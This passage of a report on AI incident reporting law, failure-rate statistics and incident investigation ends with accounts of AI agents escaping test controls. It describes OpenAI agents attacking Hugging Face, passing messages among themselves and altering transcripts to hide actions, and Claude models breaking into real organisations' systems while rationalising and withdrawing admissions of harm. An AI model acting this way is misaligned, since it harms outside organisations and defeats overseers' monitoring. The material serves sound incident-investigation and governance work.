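| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
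| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, which the Act defines by the same harms | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53: frontier models | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
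| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, with a later date for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An auditor should therefore not treat the lack of an Article 73 report in 2026 as a breach.

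The amendment did not postpone the separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has also been able to fine these providers since August 2026, according to The Next Web.

Sidhu and colleagues compare definitions of incidents and show that California's four kinds of critical safety incident are narrow. Three require actual harm: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury; a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or a catastrophic risk comes about. "Catastrophic" means events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth kind can occur before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that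 clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### The US federal steps of October 2026

The visa applications and the false police tip led the US government to act. On 9 October, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force was telling AI companies to report such incidents. The task force called reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The state laws are much clearer about the consequences for a company that doesn't report.

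At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of building the reporting system. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The next day three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

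The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has tricked into misbehaving. This is useful for research, because researchers can learn different things from an agent that breaks a rule by itself than from one that somebody has hijacked. The exclusion is less useful for deciding whether to report an incident. A company may need weeks to find out whether there was an attacker, so it should report the incident before classifying it.

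The practices also include a severity scale, drills and a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company. Hoefer adds that the agencies want companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen their controls before restarting it. Ordinary logs may not be enough if the agent under investigation could have altered them.

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face incident

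The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their intended controls, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and gained access to a limited amount of private data. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI has called the incident the most severe of its kind involving its models.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Their reading is easy to understand, because no injuries were reported and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. The only category that might fit is deception of the developer, and a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone. The incident probably wouldn't have to be reported under New York's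 law either, since it uses the same definition. New York's 72-hour deadline is much stricter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to incidents that must be reported.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but it is less clear whether it had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers only certain kinds of harm, and access to some private data may not be one of them. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes on the market, with some exceptions. But OpenAI has signed the voluntary code for general-purpose models, under which signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

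The incident fits the federal definition of a control incident well, and more clearly than it fits the other rules. But that definition has the least force, since companies are free to ignore it, and the agencies published it three months after the incident.

The case also shows why making such incidents public matters. Matias and Zhang report that other AI developers soon found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Much the same happened when news from Atlanta led Austin's schools to search their bus footage. If OpenAI had told only California and the state had kept the report confidential, the other developers might not have looked.

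Some experts think the incident had more to do with OpenAI's security than with its models. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that standard cybersecurity measures could have prevented the recent testing failures, but also suggests that Congress could create a duty to report such failures. The two views are compatible, because if the fault was ordinary, other companies probably have it too and would benefit from hearing about it.

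### GovAI's proposals

GovAI's brief, published in September 2026, recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the AI agent responsible.
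5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do so, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Recent events support the second proposal most strongly. The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the false police tip all took place during testing and affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. The fourth proposal would help those organisations most. A police department that receives a tip through an online form cannot easily find out that an AI agent sent it, or whose agent it was.

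The independent investigations in the third proposal would fill a gap in the EU's rules, which GovAI says do not require them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This is a step towards independent investigations, but an auditor the company chooses and pays is less independent than one a regulator appoints.

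### Objections about burden, liability and over-reporting

Companies already complain about reporting one event several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyberattack on a US utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. AI developers could soon face the same problem. The deadline is 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and up to 15 days in Europe, and a federal system is still to come. The largest developers have lawyers who can manage this, but it would be much harder for a small company or a hospital. New York reduced the burden by adopting California's definition. A single form that every authority accepts would reduce it further without losing any information.

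The more serious objection is liability, which McGregor blames for companies' reluctance to share their records. Hoefer points out that details that help prevent future incidents, such as which safeguards fell short, can also help someone suing over the incident being reported. The usual answer is a safe harbour, which *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also recommends. For voluntary schemes, the paper suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

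The US task force seems to be moving towards protecting those who report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, reports that in November 2026 officials advised federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes talks about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. It is unclear from these accounts how much protection AI developers themselves would get.

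Critics can reasonably object that a broad safe harbour would let a careless company escape the consequences of its conduct by reporting an incident. Aviation avoids most of this problem by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from protection. AI law could similarly protect only the report, so that a victim could not use it in court but could still sue on other evidence. The company would hold nearly all of that evidence, so this compromise would be fair only if the law also required the company to preserve its logs and give them to people it had harmed.

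Near-miss reporting could also bury regulators in trivial cases. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one session in 1,000 a safeguard blocks something the agent shouldn't do. If each block counts as a near miss, the developer will file 1,000 reports a day. A regulator whose staff can read 100 a day will leave 90% of them unread, perhaps including a serious one. A company could also hide a serious near miss on purpose by reporting all the trivial ones with it.

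This is a good reason to design the rules carefully, but a weak reason to leave out near misses altogether. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, which would allow different rules for different events. A developer might have to report within days if an agent affected an outside system, but send only a monthly summary of the attempts that its safeguards blocked. The summary could group the blocked attempts by cause and give the number of sessions in which each could have happened. The 30,000 reports a month might then become a few dozen entries, and a regulator could see whether blocked attempts from any one cause were growing faster than use of the system.

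## Turning incident counts into failure rates

A regulator can tell whether incidents are growing faster than use only if somebody measures use, and the public databases don't. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in 2024 (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024) and 962 by 10 March 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). The 2026 study by Mumtaz and colleagues started from 1,365 records. This growth of about 80% in two years has at least four possible explanations.

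The table shows how each could double a count from 100 to 200. The figures are invented.

| What changed | Uses | Qualifying failures per million uses | Share that reaches the database | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| The system fails more often | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| People use it more | 200 million | 10 | 10% | 200 |
| The press covers more failures | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
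| Editors begin to count near misses | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |

Only the second row is bad news about the system. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that nobody can tell these cases apart without a *denominator*, a measure of exposure. A denominator would only account for growth in use, so an auditor would still need to know whether reporting or definitions had changed.

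Media coverage and submitters' effort probably both affect the counts in the AI Incident Database a good deal. Its records come mainly from news and trade media, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. Richards and colleagues found that the most active submitters are or were editors of the database, so the total may depend partly on how much time a few people have. The number of media reports is an even worse measure of frequency, because one incident has 58 reports and others have one.

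The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, and some children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues describe the choice between recording a single event and recording the harm to each family separately. It is also unclear when the incident began or ended, which makes it hard to assign to a year.

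An auditor can remove some of these problems by applying today's definition to the old records, or by counting only events that nearly always get reported, such as traffic deaths. Either method makes the trend more consistent but doesn't turn the counts into a failure rate.

### Choosing a denominator

Health care shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Santoro describes three options: every model output, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient stays in a month. Its software produces 200 risk scores per stay, clinicians respond to 20,000 recommendations, and 40 patients come to harm.

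| Denominator | Amount | Rate of harm | Where it directs attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 20 per million | The model's developer |
| Recommendations with a clinician's response | 20,000 | 2 per 1,000 | The model and the clinicians together |
| Patient stays | 10,000 | 4 per 1,000 | The hospital that chose to use the system |

All three rates describe the same 40 patients. But a developer could lower the rate in the top row to five per million without helping anyone, by making the software recalculate every score four times as often.

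Recommendations are usually a better denominator than patient stays for judging a clinical tool, because each one is an occasion when the AI could change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't yet mark which decisions AI has informed, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Patient stays are easier to count, but counting them gives a stay in which AI did almost nothing the same weight as one in which it determined the treatment.

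In other fields the denominator is mostly unknown. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or how many viewers see them. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but this counts companies rather than hiring decisions, and employers don't have to disclose when AI influences a hiring decision.

A single denominator can also hide harm to a minority. If 90% of patients are harmed at a rate of 1 per 1,000 and the other 10% at a rate of 11 per 1,000, the overall rate is only 2 per 1,000. Santoro therefore wants health-care denominators broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment. To do this, an auditor has to collect the same details about uses that went well as about incidents.

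### Driverless cars

Automated driving has the best-developed failure rates of any AI application. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that happen while automation is engaged or shortly after it disengages. Waymo also voluntarily publishes its mileage.

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County show why crash counts must be compared with mileage. The company reported 69 crashes there in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to 5 October (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). But its Los Angeles cars drove about 15.3 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, three times as many as in the whole of 2024. Enrico reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026.

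The fall is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Waymo drove only 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles in 2023, so a rate of 57 crashes per million miles would amount to about eight crashes there. The reporting rules also changed. Until June 2025, the federal order covered any physical contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The amended order sets a higher damage threshold, so fewer trivial events now qualify.

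To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo focuses on crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human behind the wheel.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
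| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The bottom row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three is a small number, but even if Waymo had been lucky and nine crashes were more typical, its crash rate would still be about 85% lower than that of human drivers.

#### Matching the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

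Both rates in a comparison also have to use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. US police data for 2022 show 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes.

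Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that people never report to the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. This correction is uncertain, and under-reporting may differ between cities. But without it, the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for under-reporting.

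#### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) adjusted the count of automated-vehicle crashes instead of adding unreported human crashes. They read the descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers.

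| What remained after each step | Number |
|---|---|
| Records under the federal order | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver | 64 |

The raw records contained more than ten times as many crashes as the comparison needed. Waymo's 64 relevant crashes over about 50 million miles gave a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Deciding which crashes were relevant was subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one, and they included the "maybe" cases. They would have had to miss about two thirds of the relevant crashes for the whole advantage to disappear.

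The two approaches gave similar results for crashes with injuries. Waymo's rate was 81% lower in the IIHS study and 82% lower in Waymo's own figures, which is good evidence that the choice of method didn't produce the lower rate.

#### What remains in dispute

The results for individual cities are much less consistent. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. In Austin, the IIHS found that Waymo's rate of these crashes was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the differences between cities may reflect inconsistent standards for what is reportable to the police. Geography could also matter, since the IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area and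 did not adjust for Waymo's concentration in particular neighbourhoods.

The human benchmark also varies between cities far more than Waymo's injury rate does. Waymo's rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco, while the human rates are 1.95 and 6.71. Waymo looks better relative to people in San Francisco, although its cars are in slightly more injury crashes per mile there. An auditor should look at both rates, not just the percentage difference between them.

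Some critics think the average human driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog SF called it a "way too low" bar in a headline, and the average does include drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo can partly answer a related objection, that its cars are newer than most. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the gap.

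Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Neither comparison accounts for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. These empty miles could lower the injury rate because nobody is inside the car to be hurt, but they can't be the main reason for the result. Waymo's count includes people outside the car, and airbag crashes are also down by 82%, even though airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Empty miles matter more for a city that wants to know the risk per *trip*. If each passenger mile requires one empty mile, a trip involves twice the driving, and an 82% reduction per mile becomes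 64% per trip.

The choice of what to count can also change who seems responsible. The robotaxi was stationary in 82 of the 186 Los Angeles crashes in 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and its headline places much of the blame on other people. But removing those crashes from Waymo's total would be unfair, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. Comparing the crashes that each driver *caused* would be useful, but it would require judging fault in the same way on both sides.

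Outsiders can't calculate even a basic crash rate for other companies, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS study found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but without mileage, these counts don't show whether either company was safer than Waymo.

### How many miles would show that deaths are rare

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the hardest to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show that their death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the required distance is

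$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to that total, but the total is enough only if there are no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

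The human rate of 1.09 also comes from all US roads, including rural highways where Waymo doesn't run its service, so a fair test would need a separate rate for city streets. And Waymo collected its miles with many software versions, some long retired. On its safety page with data up to March 2026, the company said it hadn't yet driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately.

Comparisons based on more common outcomes require fewer miles. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough. Waymo's comparison uses injuries and airbag deployments, and the main IIHS result covers all police-reportable crashes. Drawing conclusions about deaths from either requires assuming that a system that avoids these crashes will also avoid deaths. That is plausible for cars but could be wrong if the system had a rare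 fault that was nearly always fatal.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Car companies have to report their crashes, but for most AI systems an unknown share of incidents is never recorded in any database. *Capture–recapture*, a method that ecologists developed to count animals, can sometimes estimate how many are missing. An ecologist marks some fish, releases them and later catches a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the larger the population must be.

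For incidents, two independent lists take the place of the two catches. If the lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ incidents and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The longer list includes 30 of the other list's 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is about $200/0.2 = 1{,}000$. The lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both. Because the overlap is only 30, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the total between roughly 700 and 1,300.

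The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories violate this assumption. Imagine 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are newsworthy and 800 are obscure. Each of two databases records 60% of the newsworthy ones and 5% of the obscure ones:

| | Newsworthy | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
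| On each list | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| On both lists | 72 | 2 | 74 |

The formula gives $160 \times 160 / 74$, or about 346, barely a third of the true number. Both databases include the famous cases, which increases their overlap and makes them look more complete than they are. The main public collections of AI incidents all depend heavily on the press, so an estimate from any two of them is best treated as a minimum.

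Combining lists with different origins, such as a hospital's complaints and an insurer's claims, works better, but someone has to match the records carefully. If the two lists in the earlier example shared 40 incidents, but ten of the matches were missed because the wording differed, the estimate would be 1,000 instead of 750. Even with perfect lists, the method can't estimate the number of incidents that had no chance of appearing on either one.

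### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have long had to work with reports of side effects without reliable figures on use. One of their tools is *disproportionality analysis*, which asks whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Here is an invented example with AI models:

| | Reports of invented citations | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
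| Model X | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| All other models | 100 | 4,000 | 2.5% |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is $10\%/2.5\% = 4$. Model X easily meets a common drug-safety rule of thumb for when to look more closely, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a statistical test suggesting that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The ratio of 4 compares shares of reports, so model X could still invent citations less often than the other models. If people used model X 40 million times and the other models 20 million times, model X would have one report of an invented citation per million uses and the others would have five. Its ratio would be high only because people report so few *other* problems with it. If its developer fixed a fault that had produced 200 of those other reports, invented citations would rise to 20% of its reports and the ratio to 8, even though the model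 invented citations as often as before.

Differences between users can have the same effect. Lawyers check citations and have reason to complain about false ones, so a model popular with law firms will attract more reports of them. Publicity can also increase reports, because people look for a problem they have just read about. An auditor who finds a high ratio should therefore test a random sample of the model's citations before concluding how often it invents them.

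### Reports on AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers have to file these reports, so the record might be fuller than a database built from news. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023, and found 943 reports. Nearly all of them involved fewer than five devices, notably a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes.

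Those two were not necessarily the most dangerous. Patients may use a glucose monitor several times a day, and they can notice a reading that doesn't fit how they feel. A radiologist whose software misses a tumour may have no reason to suspect an error until much later, if ever. The FDA warns that its reports can't establish how often events occur, since it doesn't know how many go unreported or how much people use each device.

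The forms also leave out much of what someone investigating an AI system would want to know. Babic, Cohen and colleagues point out that the FDA designed its categories for conventional devices. None of these categories is a good fit for a model that became less accurate because its patients differed from those in its training data, or because the link between symptoms and disease had changed.

Readers of an incident report often can't tell whether the AI was involved. An AI medical device also has sensors, screens and cables, which can fail without any fault in the model. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 might concern the AI and that another 148 contained too little information to decide. The true share of reports that concern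 the AI could be anywhere from almost none to about 60%.

### Before blaming the AI

A difference in rates is evidence against an AI system only if the comparison is fair. An auditor should check that:

- both sides use the same definition of a failure and the same unit of exposure;
- failures are about equally likely to be recorded on both sides, or a correction allows for the difference;
- the cases were about equally difficult;
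- the difference is too large to be chance.

Difficulty is easy to overlook, because people often choose when to use AI. Suppose doctors use an AI tool mainly for severely ill patients:

| Harm per decision | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 2,000 (0.05%) | 9 of 9,000 (0.1%) |
| All cases | 41 of 10,000 (0.41%) | 19 of 10,000 (0.19%) |

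Harm follows AI-assisted decisions more than twice as often as unassisted ones overall, even though the risk with AI is half as high among both severe and mild cases. Comparing severe and mild cases separately solves the problem here, but doctors may also decide whether to use AI based on signs of illness that nobody recorded. Santoro makes the same point about rates of harm per AI-assisted decision, arguing that even a perfect count can't show that AI caused the harm without a controlled comparison with unassisted care, ideally a randomised one.

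When randomisation isn't possible, a large difference is more convincing than a small one, because a 10% gap could easily come from a change in reporting or a slightly different mix of cases. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, which seems very unlikely after the IIHS obtained almost the same figure by another method. But that reduction reflects the whole service, including the choice of roads and the remote staff who help the cars, as well as the driving software. To judge a single software release, Waymo would need a randomised comparison with the previous one.

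## Investigating one incident to find the fault behind it

A failure rate can show that one release is worse than another, but it can't show why. To find the cause, an investigator usually has to take a single incident apart. In one respect this is easier with an AI model than with an aircraft, because the investigator can put the same model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail to see whether it acts differently. A thorough investigation has six steps:

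1. Preserve the records, including the exact version of the model, before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
2. Reconstruct events in order, and mark the points where the model could have stopped.
3. Search for similar cases, including in places where nobody has complained.
4. Rerun the model from the marked points with one fact changed.
5. Use the reruns to test rival explanations.
6. Turn the result into a new test, and run it on later models.

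Anthropic's investigation in 2026 of its own models is an unusually detailed public example.

### How the cases came to light

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest was in April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

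All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 outside machines installed it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after the intended target shut down.

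### What to save before fixing anything

A repair can destroy evidence, as happened at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an outage on 4 July, when AI agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI investigated, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy of the server. The switch erased messages that agents had been leaving for one another on the old server. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were exchanging messages through the new server, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The erased messages were evidence of a problem that the repair did not solve, though saving them would have helped only if somebody had read them in time.

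Investigators also need to be able to run the model. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could read what those agents had done but could not test what they would have done if one fact had been different.

Even a complete set of records may contain false entries. Agents in the OpenAI incident found ways to disguise some of their actions, and about 7% of the *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning and actions, contained altered entries. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. This is a reason to compare transcripts with logs that the model could not change.

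Wijk and colleagues also checked for missing records. They took 100 random messages that agents had sent and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

### Searching for similar cases

Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to find the runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the agent left out a set that included this incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an outside review. Nobody had checked the omitted runs for break-ins, so a better method of spotting them would not have helped.

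Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test of the search. A search that catches 70% of such incidents would find all four about 24% of the time, because $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any unknown ones, since Anthropic designed the wider search after it had seen them. Anthropic could have measured the search's sensitivity better by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts.

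### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's July report called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a test. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulations. The report also noted that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, which Anthropic took as a reason for cautious optimism.

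The evidence about the models' beliefs came mainly from their own written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged them. When security companies' automated scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors.

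In September, Anthropic wrote that it had been wrong to make confident claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was *recklessness*, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

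The first explanation was sensible to consider. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out that a model can do something bad for a benign reason, and that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's mistake was to publish its explanation before testing it. It had good reason to publish the facts quickly, so that other companies could check their own tests, but it could have left the cause open.

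Anthropic corrected two factual details in its September report the day after publishing it. One correction was that the research model had entered a single neighbouring system, not several.

### Changing one fact at a time

To test the explanations, Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times for each edit. In longer reruns, another model imitated the replies of outside systems, and an AI grader judged whether the tested model still took the harmful action.

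The results for Mythos 5 did not fit any simple account of its motives:

| Possible explanation | Expected result if true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It honestly thought the internet was simulated | Signs of a real system make it stop | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| It did not care whether the systems were real | Nothing about reality makes it stop | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time |
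| It continued because it had already started | A reminder of the limits works best when it is recent | It stopped 90% of the time just after a reminder, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier |
| It was hiding what it believed | It gives a different answer in private | It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers that it was told were private, and in 13% of the others |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence of recklessness. Mythos 5 would stop if it was certain the systems were real, but it carried on when it had only acknowledged that they might be. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns. The last row is weaker evidence, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

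The case for biased reasoning is good but less clear-cut. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. But the copies were asked directly, while the original model had to raise the subject itself. The copies also had not read the false instruction that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Some of the gap would therefore be expected even from an unbiased reader with the same instructions.

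Other results are harder to excuse. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. Later in the run, that share fell almost to zero, even though there was more evidence that the systems were real. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

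Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The output gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but it can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

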